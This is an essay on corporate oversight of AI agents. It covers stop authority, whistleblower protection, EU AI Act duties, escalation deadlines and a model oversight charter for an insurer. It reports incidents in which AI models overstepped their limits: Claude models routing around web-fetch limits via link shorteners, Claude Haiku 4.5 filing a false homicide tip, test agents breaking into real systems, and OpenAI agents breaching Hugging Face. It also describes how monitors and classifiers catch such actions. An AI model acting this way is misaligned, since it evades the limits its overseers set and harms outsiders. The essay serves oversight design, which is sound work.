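Paying for an employee's legal advice is cheap by comparison. The firm could fund ten hours with a lawyer of her choice and receive a bill that doesn't say what they discussed. Early advice matters because she could easily spend most of the 180 days allowed for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint hoping that things will improve. Ten hours would not cover a case like Murray's, and few firms will finance a long lawsuit against themselves. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, helps people at AI companies find lawyers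 and offers grants for their defence.

At AI developers, shares and visas can matter more than salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic have median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in shares or similar rights. A dismissed employee can lose the shares she has not yet received and, if she is foreign, may also lose the right to stay in the country. The firm could instead keep her on paid leave until the dispute ends, with her shares still accumulating and her visa still in force. This would also give the firm less to gain from dragging the case out.

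Following people's careers makes hidden retaliation easier to find. JD Supra's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* suggests choosing three to five measures and checking them for 90 days after a case closes. Useful measures would include meeting invitations, changes in duties, appraisal scores and pay rises. Ninety days may be enough to notice that someone is no longer invited to meetings, but promotions take longer, so the firm should continue checking for about three years. Someone outside the person's line of management should do the checking, and only for people whose names the oversight office already has. Visitors to the ombuds must not be included in these checks.

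When few people have reported, a low promotion rate among them may be due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of comparable staff are promoted within three years. If only two of ten reporters are, the chance of a result that low or lower without retaliation is about 17 per cent. If only eight of 40 are, the chance is below 1 per cent, and the committee should ask for an explanation. A small firm will never have enough reporters for this comparison, but an outside director could ask each of them, six months and two years after the report, how work has been since.

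## Authority to stop an agent and escalate a finding

An overseer who is safe from retaliation may still have to wait for a reply while the payment agent keeps sending money twice. Suppose she finds the fault two days after it begins, the accounts manager takes two weeks to answer her, and engineers need another day to change the agent. At 96 double payments a day, the firm would make 1,632 double payments over those 17 days. If she could halt the agent within an hour of finding the fault, the firm would make about 196.

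### From advice to a halt

A firm can give her anything from a right to advise to a right to switch the agent off.

| Power | What she could do about the payment agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend that the manager hold matching amounts for review | He can ignore her |
| Demand a written answer | Make him accept or reject the recommendation, with reasons, by a set date | The agent keeps paying in the meantime |
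| Delay | Postpone an update for five days while she tests it | Everyone waiting for the launch will hurry her |
| Veto | Refuse to let the agent handle a new kind of payment | Managers may treat whatever she lets through as approved |
| Halt | Suspend the running agent without asking him | Suppliers wait for their money, and she may be wrong |

Federal inspectors general (IGs) mostly work at the weak end of this range. They can only recommend changes, because managers answer to Congress for the programme and an IG who gave orders would soon be running it. US law requires the agency's head to decide how to respond to an audit recommendation within six months. In that time, the payment agent would make about 17,500 double payments. An agency can also accept a recommendation and then not carry it out. IGs list these open recommendations in their regular reports to Congress, which may embarrass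 an agency into acting but can't force it to.

A written answer is still worth having. It takes the manager an hour and leaves a record that he knew about the fault and chose to accept it. For slow problems, such as the purchasing agent whose owner left the firm in May, a written answer may be all the overseer needs.

### Approving an agent and then auditing it

The main argument against giving an overseer stronger powers is that if she approves a decision, she later has to judge her own work. If she signs off a payment agent in March and finds double payments in June, her report has to explain why she missed the problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments, is in a similar position.

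The objection is strongest against a rule that nothing may launch without the overseer's signature, because her signature makes her partly responsible for everything that launches. A power to block compromises her less, because she can examine the three riskiest launches of the year, block one and say nothing about the rest, as long as the firm doesn't advertise her silence as approval. Halting an agent compromises her least, because she decides only that it should not run while somebody finds out what is wrong. But if she then dictates how engineers should repair it, she will again be judging her own design.

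Nor does she need to be certain before she halts an agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each double payment costs the firm $400, so four an hour cost $1,600, and that a halt costs $300 an hour in late fees and overtime. Halting while she checks is worthwhile if

chance the alarm is right × $1,600 > $300

which is true whenever that chance is above about 19 per cent. If suppliers return half the money, the threshold rises to about 38 per cent. For an agent that controls a hospital's drug orders, a halt could itself hurt people, and the same calculation might favour slowing the agent down instead.

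Firms could combine speed with independence by letting one group halt agents and another audit them. In the three lines model, a duty desk in the second line would watch the agents and stop them when necessary, while an audit team would review the desk's decisions, including a sample of alarms after which it did nothing. The auditors would not have made these decisions themselves, so they would have no reason to defend them. The desk could also work in shifts to cover an agent that runs day and night, whereas a single overseer working 40 hours a week would be present for less than a quarter of that time.

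The split has its own problems. Each group may assume the other is watching the purchasing agent. If both rely on the same AI monitor, both may miss the same fault. If the desk reports to the finance chief, it may never halt an agent that saves him money. A firm would be sensible to give the head of agent oversight an emergency power to halt an agent when the desk will not, and to have internal audit, which never uses the power, review each case afterwards. In a firm too small for two groups, an outside accountant could do that review.

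### What a stop has to reach

Microsoft says that an authorised person should always be able to stop an agent. This is a good principle, but it leaves open who that person is, what evidence they need and whether the agent will really stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping a system depends as much on institutions as on a button, and compares agents with older machines. Anyone may stop an escalator, and it simply stops. A chemical plant has to be shut down in a particular order, and railway operators have to consider how a halted train affects the trains behind it. With AI agents, several companies may control different parts of the system, and stopping the activity in one part can leave it running in another.

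If the duty officer halts the payment agent, payments the agent has already released may still be queued at the bank, and the purchasing agent may keep resending bills marked urgent. A proper stop would therefore include cancelling the queued payments, pausing the purchasing agent and saving the logs before anyone restarts the software.

Telling an agent to stop is a weak way of stopping it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. This behaviour suggests that a firm should stop an agent by removing something the agent cannot restore, such as its access to the bank, although the models in this case were not resisting a shutdown. GRC Report's *The “AI Employee” Is a Governance Failure Waiting to Happen*, an opinion piece by a risk manager,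 recommends that every agent have a named human owner and access that the firm can revoke instantly.

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. They found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where somebody could have stopped it but nobody did, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, such as a person with the authority to act, and mostly technical for agents and physical harms.

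The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how rare stops are, because a system stopped early may never cause an incident worth recording. Two language models can also make the same coding mistakes. Still, the result for agents should concern a firm that has written a stop clause but not built the switch.

A stop can also halt more than it needs to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, an accounts department that can only switch its agent on or off would have to stop all the agent's work to block payments to one bad supplier. It should be able to hold one supplier's payments, or all payments above a certain sum, while the agent continues its other work.

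### What Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require

The EU AI Act sets rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems and divides the work between the company that provides a system and the firm that uses it. Under Article 14, which is mainly about design, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

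Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an agent screens job applicants, for example, the overseer would need to be able to recognise an unfair rejection, know how that agent fails, and have the authority to overrule it. The firm must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay.

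The EU postponed these duties in 2026, so they do not yet apply. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Many agents will remain outside the rules even then. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent counts as high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or intended for one of eight listed areas, which do not include paying suppliers. They also doubt that the act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people.

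The act leaves firms to settle the difficult details for the agents it does cover. For example, an overseer might have the authority to stop an agent, only for her manager to overrule her an hour later. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

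### Authority that people do not use

Even a clear right to stop a machine may go unused. One morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, and some of the riders had been willing to help.

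A less visible danger is that an overseer may trust an AI agent more than she should. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of this "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias may explain why people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors in Shi and colleagues' study.

What a firm calls its agent may further weaken oversight. It is widely repeated that people catch 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI is called an employee, but the original experiment supports a narrower claim. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the 18 per cent figure in its summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article and attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers.

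*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. About a week later, the managers who returned had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 on the department's organisation chart, or a human employee called Alex. Within each field, all three groups reviewed the same documents. The analysis covered 813 managers.

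Calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to any main outcome across the whole sample. It had an effect only among the 23 per cent of surveyed managers who said their firms already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. In that group, the label lowered a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms by 16 per cent, from 44 points to about 37. Managers also asked for an additional review more often, up 22 percentage points from 50 per cent. They assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, one manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong, people ask why an agent named Kevin made a mistake.

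If the 23 per cent held among the 813, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or little more than 60 for each label. An effect that appears in a group that small but not in the full sample could be partly luck. The researchers did check whether firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did, which supports the finding. But the experiment tested document review, so it doesn't show whether anyone would hesitate to halt ALEX-3. Firms still lose little by acting on the finding. They can list the payment agent in the software inventory, with the accounts manager as its owner, and leave it off the organisation chart.

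In the same experiment, 98 per cent of the comparison group asked for an additional review when it was free. Only 45 per cent of managers asked for one when the researchers rewarded them for asking after a poor review and penalised them for asking after a good one. A free escalation channel may therefore flood the overseer with referrals, while a small penalty for unnecessary ones can more than halve the number. Fixed triggers avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether a problem is worth referring.

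### A false murder tip and an 81-day delay

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was using its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

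The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for breaches of the instructions might also have let the tip through.

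Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report two days after that. Almost nine-tenths of the 81-day delay in telling the police therefore passed before Anthropic found the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

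Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip only after Anthropic contacted them. It was in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to the department. The spam filter kept the tip from misleading detectives, but it also removed the chance that a detective would call to ask about it. A firm cannot rely on the people its agent affects to report a problem.

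The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police are harder to judge. Anthropic was dealing with several incidents involving government websites, and it briefed the White House and notified each agency. It may have spent some of that time checking facts. But a short warning needs few facts, and the police could have removed the tip while Anthropic finished its inquiry. Anthropic says the incidents it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but it could not have known that about this one until somebody looked into it.

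*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier search that also missed a case. Anthropic used an AI agent to help search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three, but it left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. On 9 September, it reported no other case as severe, 19 days before it found the false tip.

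Most of the delay in these cases came before anybody had a finding to escalate, so giving the overseer a stop button would not have shortened it. When an action takes seconds, software has to make the first halt. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since built for its tests, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. It checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access, and when it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm does little harm in a test, but in the accounts department it could leave a supplier unpaid, so a person needs to check each halt quickly.

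### Triggers and deadlines

The firm should write its triggers in numbers wherever it can. People can argue over what counts as a "serious malfunction" when they need to act quickly, so a trigger such as ten double payments in a day is better. Limits on losses are particularly easy to automate. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that an AI agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Software that froze the agent's spending after the first $100 of losses could have ended the experiment sooner, without anyone having to judge whether the malfunction was serious.

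The figures below are illustrative, and a firm should set its own from its records.

| What happens | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a system it has no permission to use, or tries to alter its log | Software suspends the agent, and the duty officer checks | Immediately, with a person looking within an hour |
| The matching program finds more than ten double payments in a day | The duty officer holds the affected payments or halts the agent | One hour |
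| The overseer reports a fault, but the agent can safely keep running | The accounts manager accepts or rejects the finding in writing | Five working days |
| The manager rejects a serious finding or misses the deadline | The chief executive decides, and the committee's chair gets a copy | The next working day |
| The agent may have harmed someone outside the firm | The oversight office tells them what the firm knows so far | Three days after the finding |

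The second row uses a simple comparison program because an AI checker's false alarms would exceed the limit every morning, and the duty officer would soon start ignoring them.

If the manager misses the deadline, the finding should move up automatically, so that the overseer does not have to choose between waiting and reporting him. Missing the deadline should also inconvenience the manager. If he has not answered after five working days, the agent could start holding all matching amounts for human review until he does. This would give him a reason to reply and make the firm safer while it waited.

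The three-day limit for telling outsiders resembles a rule many firms already follow under European data protection law, which generally gives a firm 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data and lets it supply missing details later. A first notice about an agent could give just the time, the action and a telephone number. The general counsel should be able to correct the notice's wording but not hold it past the deadline. The three days should start when the firm has good reason to suspect its agent, because confirming the suspicion can take longer than that. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took four days after the break-in ended to trace it to its own agents.

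### Restarting the agent

Stopping an agent creates pressure to restart it. Invoices pile up, suppliers call, and the accounts manager can point to a cost that grows every hour. Without a rule for when the agent may restart, the firm will probably restart it once the complaints become strong enough.

Anthropic set conditions for ending its recent halts. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. When it paused some training and moved teams to security work, each team had to meet security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The models it withdrew in June returned in stages by 1 July, after it had trained a classifier to block the method people had used to bypass the safeguards.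 Conditions like these are much better than a fixed date for resuming, although in the first two cases Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them.

In the accounts department, the duty officer should write down the restart conditions within a day of the halt, before the backlog makes lenient conditions tempting. The agent's owner would then have to either explain the cause or show that the firm has contained it, and also show on a test copy that the repair works. If the agent still paid one invoice in a hundred twice, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of processing 300 invoices without a double payment, and less than a 1 per cent chance of processing 500. The test should therefore use at least 500 invoices, including plenty that suppliers sent in two formats, because a sample without them would not show whether the repair works.

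The accounts manager should propose the restart, because he will be responsible for the agent afterwards. Somebody who neither runs the agent nor ordered the halt should confirm that the agent has met the written conditions. In a large firm, the second-line risk officer could do this, which would leave the overseer free to audit the decision later. For the first two days, the agent might handle a tenth of the invoices and hold every payment above $5,000 for a person to review.

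Sometimes the firm will need to restart an agent before anyone understands the fault, for example if hundreds of small suppliers depend on being paid that week. The chief executive should be able to authorise this in writing, with a lower payment limit and an expiry date, and the committee's chair should get a copy the same day. If the authorisation expires before anyone has explained the fault, the agent should stop again automatically.

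## A worked charter and ways to test it

The power to halt an agent is of little use to an overseer who can't read the agent's logs or who can be fired for halting it. A firm should therefore write all the overseer's powers and protections into one charter. Our example is an invented insurer with 3,000 employees and 400 AI agents. Most of the agents draft letters or summarise documents, but about 60 can pay a claim, refuse one or change a customer's policy. The insurer already has a chief risk officer, a compliance department, internal auditors and an ombuds. It now adds an agent oversight office with a head, a deputy and eight analysts.

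### The charter

| Term | What the insurer agrees to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The office finds out what agents do, reports faults of any kind and checks that managers correct them. It does not build, approve or run agents. | Overseers should not have to judge their own work |
| Appointment and removal | A committee of independent directors appoints the head for a probationary year and then a four-year term. Removing her takes a listed cause, a hearing and two-thirds of the independent directors. Closing or moving the office takes the same vote. | Executives should not be able to get rid of someone who reviews their agents |
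| Reporting | The committee approves her plan and sets her pay. She sends findings to the committee and the chief executive at the same time, and managers may add a reply. | A manager's summary could leave out whatever embarrasses him |
| Budget | The committee hears her request directly and funds at least one analyst for every 50 agents, plus reserved computing time. Staff receive fixed salaries. | The number of agents can grow faster than the office |
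| Access | The office can search all logs, instructions, permissions and incident records, and interview anyone. The committee's chair settles disputes within two working days. | Managers could otherwise gain by delaying |
| Stop authority | A duty desk under the chief risk officer halts agents at fixed limits. The head of oversight can halt one if the desk does not, and internal audit reviews each halt. | An agent can lose money faster than a committee can meet |
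| Protection | A director reviews any serious action against the office's staff. For two years after a report, the director also reviews every such action in the department concerned. | The people who know most about an agent often work for its owner |
| Publication | Each year the firm publishes the number of findings, how many managers corrected and how long that took. The head may say if cuts to a published report changed its meaning. | Directors will find it harder to ignore a fault that outsiders can ask about |

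Eight analysts cannot examine 400 agents closely. If they work in pairs and each review takes four weeks, they can finish about 44 reviews a year. Each year the office might review 30 of the 60 riskier agents, so that each gets a full review every two years, plus ten it picks at random from the rest. That leaves time for four reviews of problems that come up. Between reviews, software would check the logs.

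### Which duties can share an office

Two duties conflict if an office that held both would have to judge its own decisions, or if doing one duty would break a promise it made under the other. The insurer's compliance department approves new agents, so it cannot also audit those approvals. The duty desk cannot audit its own halts. An ombuds who investigated complaints would have to give up confidentiality.

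The oversight office can also run the hotline for reporting faults in agents, because anyone who uses a hotline expects an investigation. It can teach claims staff how agents tend to fail, as long as the staff still write the agents' rules themselves.

The insurer could put agent oversight inside internal audit, which already answers to the board. That would avoid an extra layer of management, but agent oversight would compete with financial audits for staff. The IIA's *Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) reports that more North American organisations cut their audit budgets and staff in 2025 than in the year before. If the insurer chooses this arrangement, it should keep a separate budget for agent oversight and have someone outside internal audit review the emergency halts.

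### One faulty payment

At noon on a Thursday, a few days after a storm, an employee in the claims department removes a rule from the agent that settles home insurance claims. The rule held any claim with two payees until a person had looked at it, and 2,000 claims are waiting. The agent now pays both the roofer and the policyholder for the same repair about 20 times a day, and the extra payments average $4,500. The program that checks for double payments compares payee, amount and date, so it misses these because the payees differ.

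On Monday morning a policyholder clicks the link on her payment notice and reports that the insurer has already paid her roofer. The message goes straight to the oversight office. An analyst searches the log, finds dozens of similar cases and sees that they began just after the change on Thursday. She asks the duty desk to halt the agent. The duty officer hesitates, because no alarm has gone off and families with damaged roofs need their money. At noon the head of oversight uses her own power to hold only the claims with two payees, while the agent keeps paying the others. By then the agent has made 80 extra payments, worth $360,000.

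That afternoon she writes to the claims director, the chief executive and the committee's chair. On Tuesday a claims handler tells an analyst that the director asked for the rule to be removed, knowing that the agent would pay some claims twice. The director has five working days to answer, and on the following Monday he rejects the finding. He argues that delays after a storm hurt customers more than a few duplicate payments do, and that most people will return the money. The next day the chief executive agrees with him and wants the agent back at full speed.

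The committee holds a special meeting on Wednesday, nine days after the halt. The directors accept that speed mattered, so they lend the claims department 12 people to review the held claims. They also restore the rule, tell the 80 customers what happened and reduce the savings that determine the director's bonus by any money the firm can't recover. The agent may settle claims with two payees again once it passes a test on old ones.

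Taking away any one term could have changed the result.

| Missing term | What would probably have happened |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The office deals only with breaches of law, so it forwards the policyholder's message to customer service, which asks her to return the money |
| Appointment and removal | The chief executive puts the head on leave on Tuesday, before the committee meets |
| Reporting | The committee reads about "a payment issue after the storm" in the claims department's next quarterly summary |
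| Budget | Three analysts cover 400 agents, and the message waits two weeks for an answer |
| Access | The claims department supplies an extract on Friday that does not show who changed the instructions |
| Stop authority | The agent makes another 180 extra payments, worth $810,000, before the committee meets |
| Protection | The handler keeps quiet, and the office reports a software error |
| Publication | The directors restore the rule, but nobody outside asks about it when the department removes it again after the next storm |

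Some of these failures would be much easier to notice than others. If the charter left out the power to halt, the extra $810,000 would show up in the accounts. But if it didn't protect the handler, the committee would receive a competent report that blamed the software, and would have no reason to think anything was missing. If the insurer's executives won't accept the whole charter, its directors should give up stop authority before protection, access or direct reporting, because an expensive delay will give them evidence for adding it later. Waiting for such a delay would be a mistake if the agent could injure people.

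### A 60-person firm

A hypothetical freight broker with 60 employees and a dozen agents cannot employ ten overseers, or perhaps even one. It could share an overseer with four other firms of similar size, and she would spend one day a week at each of the five. The firms would pay into a joint account under a three-year contract, so that no single firm could end her job by refusing to pay. They should not be competitors, because she would see all their prices and customers.

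Alternatively, the broker could buy about 25 days of work a year from an accounting firm. This is simpler and brings in people with wider experience, but the accountants will want the contract renewed and may hope to sell the broker other services. An outside director, or an adviser if the broker has none, should choose the firm, receive its findings and approve any decision to end the contract early.

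With either arrangement, the overseer is away most of the time. She needs a permanent login that lets her search the logs remotely, and the broker's staff must be able to halt an agent. Any employee could have that right, with automatic spending limits as a backstop, and the overseer would review the halts on her next visit. Confidentiality is harder to arrange because people in a firm of 60 will see who went into the room with her, so employees should also be able to call her outside work.

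The broker can also reduce the oversight it needs. If only two of the 12 agents can send money or sign contracts, she can spend most of her 25 days on those two.

### A developer whose founder controls the board

An AI developer may be able to afford every term in the insurer's charter, but its overseer is still unprotected if the founder holds most of the votes, because he can replace any director who refuses to dismiss the overseer.

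Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority over a government-led project's key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or expand a system's permissions. A founder could appoint the same experts and promise to obey them, but without such a law, their authority would depend on the founder keeping that promise.

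The developer therefore has to entrust some of the terms to outsiders. An outside evaluator could receive each serious finding at the same time as the founder. The contract could let the evaluator announce, without revealing technical secrets, that the company had dismissed the head of oversight, closed her office or overruled a halt. The founder could still overrule her, but he could not do so secretly. He is most likely to agree to this while raising money, when investors can insist on it.

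Other parts of Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which draws on interviews with experts, would suit a private developer with little change. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing effort behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause. She also wants a channel for settling disagreements, not just recording them, with a surrogate to speak for the anonymous dissenter.

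### What IGs' savings figures measure

A firm that pays for such an office will want to know whether it works. Inspectors general answer by comparing the savings they identify with their budgets. According to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for the 2025 financial year, their offices identified $65.6 billion in "potential savings" on budgets of about $3.9 billion, or roughly $17 for every dollar. The figure for 2024 was about $18, and CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2025) called the total "monetary accomplishments", a less accurate name than "potential savings".

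About $45 billion of the 2025 total comes from audit recommendations. Auditors thought agencies could put $22.9 billion to better use, and they questioned another $22.1 billion of spending. Agency managers may disagree with either kind of recommendation. The remaining $20.6 billion consists of fines, settlements, repayments and similar sums from investigations, some of which the government may never collect. If the government collected all of that and agencies saved half of what the auditors recommended, the return would be about $11 per dollar. If it collected the same amount but agencies ignored every recommendation, the return would be about $5. Cato Institute's *Trump Cuts Inspectors General* calls the return good if most of the savings materialise.

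The totals also swing too much to measure quality. IGs recommended putting $74.6 billion to better use in 2023 and $26.4 billion in 2024, but the quality of their work is very unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in a year. DoD OIG, the Defense Department's office, reported a return of $8 per dollar for the 2025 financial year. VA OIG, the Veterans Affairs office, reported $28 for the first half of the same year on its podcast, *Veteran Oversight Now*. The two offices examine very different programmes, so the gap is weak evidence of which has better auditors.

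Critics object that such figures measure an office's output but not its effects. In *Strengthening Government Watchdogs*, Hempowicz told Congress on behalf of POGO that the ratio is self-reported and that the statistics IGs must supply encourage easy work with little impact. An office can raise its count of reports by splitting a long one in two. Eichenthal and colleagues would judge an office by whether fraud and waste decline. CIGIE's acting chair concedes that the numbers describe output and "do not tell the entire story".

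An office can shrink and still report a high ratio, because a smaller budget makes the return on each dollar look better. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that Cabinet departments' IG offices are issuing fewer audits and investigations, and that the average office has over 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024. If the cuts fell on work that deters fraud without recovering money, the ratio could rise while the government lost more.

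The insurer's office would face the same temptation. It could claim to have saved $810,000 by halting the claims agent nine days before the committee met. But if the duty officer would have changed his mind on Tuesday, the halt saved only $90,000.

### Comparing audited units with others

A better test compares business units that had an audit with similar units that did not. In *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (2020), Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues made this comparison and found that perceived risk fell more in the audited units. The unaudited units give some idea of what would have happened without an audit, which a savings figure does not. However, the study measured how risky people thought the units were, so the audits may have made the units safer or may only have reassured the people who rated them.

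The insurer can do better because it can count errors. Its plan already includes ten lower-risk agents that the office picks at random for review. If the office also randomly picks ten that it will not review, it can run the same checks on both groups a year later and compare their error rates. Ten agents in each group will reveal only a large effect, but repeating this every year would give 40 in each group after four years. The riskier agents should stay out of the experiment because leaving one unreviewed could cause too much damage.

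### Peer review and complaints about overseers

Federal IG offices also examine one another. Government auditing standards require each audit office to have an outside peer review at least every three years, and CIGIE manages the schedule. The reviewers check whether an office's quality control system meets the standards, so an office could pass while auditing the wrong programmes.

Complaints about IGs and their senior staff go to CIGIE's Integrity Committee, made up mostly of other IGs. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reports that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, took up 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Many complaints are duplicates or concern matters outside the committee's authority, so the small number of investigations is not by itself evidence of failure. But one employee was deciding alone which complaints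 were frivolous, although the committee's policy required a lawyer to check.

The law gives the committee 150 days to finish an investigation. GAO examined a non-representative sample of five investigations, and the quickest took 427 days. The committee borrows investigators from IG offices but had trouble finding offices willing to lend them. It assumed that peer reviewers would check the quality of the borrowed investigators' work, but it knew of no reviewer who had selected one of these cases. CIGIE accepted GAO's recommendations.

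Unclear rules about who investigates an overseer can also give managers a pretext for removing the overseer. Hempowicz gives the example of Steve Linick, the State Department's IG, whom the president removed in 2020. A senior department official defended the removal partly on the ground that Linick had not referred a suspected leak from his office to the Integrity Committee. Linick had asked the Defense Department's IG to investigate it instead. The committee later concluded that he had done nothing improper and that its own policy had gaps.

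Congress may abolish both checks in their present form. In the summer of 2026 a House committee approved a bill to close CIGIE and give its work to the White House budget office, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). By late September the House had not scheduled a vote. The bill would also eliminate the Integrity Committee, according to CREW's *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE*. Both organisations are campaigning against the bill. GAO's findings are a good reason to repair the Integrity Committee, but the bill would put the president's staff in charge of standards for the people who audit his administration.

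At the insurer, a complaint about the head of oversight should go to the committee's chair, who would hire an outside lawyer and set a 60-day deadline. The claims director may complain about her like anyone else, but his complaint should not suspend her work.

### Outside reviews of internal audit

Internal audit teams have a similar system. Their professional standard, quoted in IIA-Australia's *Selecting an External Quality Assessment (EQA) Assessor* (2025), requires a qualified, independent outsider to assess them at least every five years. A team may instead assess itself and have an outsider validate the result, which could suit the freight broker's shared overseer.

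The head of audit helps select the assessor, which gives assessors who want more work a reason to be lenient. The profession also partly assesses itself. *External Quality Assessment Successful Practices and Enhancement Observations* (Kahl, 2025) draws on assessments by a service of the IIA, which also writes the standards. An assessor can still discover that a team lacks skills or that managers interfere with its plan. For agent oversight, the committee should choose the assessor. Five years between assessments is too long, since few of the 400 agents will still be running in their present form. Every two years would be better, and the assessor should repeat several finished reviews as well as read the office's procedures.

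### Four measures for agent oversight

The committee also needs figures between those visits. Four seem useful, although people can manipulate all of them.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that the office finds and reports | A colleague warns the office, or the tester plants easy faults | An outsider plants them, and only the committee's chair has the list |
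| Time from event to report | The office starts the clock when it opens a case, or sends vague warnings early | Count from the first faulty action in the log, and list the slowest cases |
| Share of findings acted on | The office recommends what managers already want, or managers close findings with a promise | A second reviewer tests a sample of closed findings |
| Overseers' later careers | A manager arranges a reward at a supplier, or waits until the tracking ends | Follow all leavers for five years, and repeat the last reviews of anyone who joins a team they reviewed |

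The tester could plant a fault safely by submitting invented claims that lead the agent to pay twice into accounts the insurer owns. Suppose the office finds 14 of 20 planted faults in a year, or 70 per cent, and also finds 35 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 real faults (35 ÷ 0.7), and the office missed about 15. It probably missed more, because people tend to plant faults they can imagine, and those are easier to find. The sample is also small. An office that finds only half of all faults would still find 14 or more of 20 about 6 per cent of the time, so the committee shouldn't read much into a change from 14 to 12.

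Planted faults can also test for capture. Half could threaten no one's reputation, and half could appear to threaten a senior manager's bonus. If the office's logs show that it noticed both kinds equally often but reported fewer of the second, the committee should suspect capture. The chair would have to reveal the test before anyone disciplined the manager, and after the first such test the overseers would be on their guard.

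When the committee measures time, the starting point matters most. In the storm case, the head of oversight reported the fault within hours of the policyholder's message but four days after the first extra payment. Both figures are useful, because the first shows how quickly the office works and the second shows how long the firm was exposed. Neither includes undiscovered faults, so an office that catches only obvious ones will look fast.

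If managers act on 95 per cent of findings, it could mean that they respect the office or that the office has stopped asking for anything difficult. The committee can tell which by looking separately at findings that would cost a manager money, and by comparing the share acted on with the results for planted faults. Nobody's pay should depend on this share, because overseers would soon learn to make the recommendations managers like.

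Analysts' career moves take the longest to provide useful evidence. An analyst who leaves to become a product manager in claims may have earned the job with tough, accurate reviews or with lenient ones. An office of ten may lose only one or two people a year, so an average would mean little. The committee's chair could instead meet each leaver in private, ask which finding they most regret softening, and have someone re-examine the agent it concerned.
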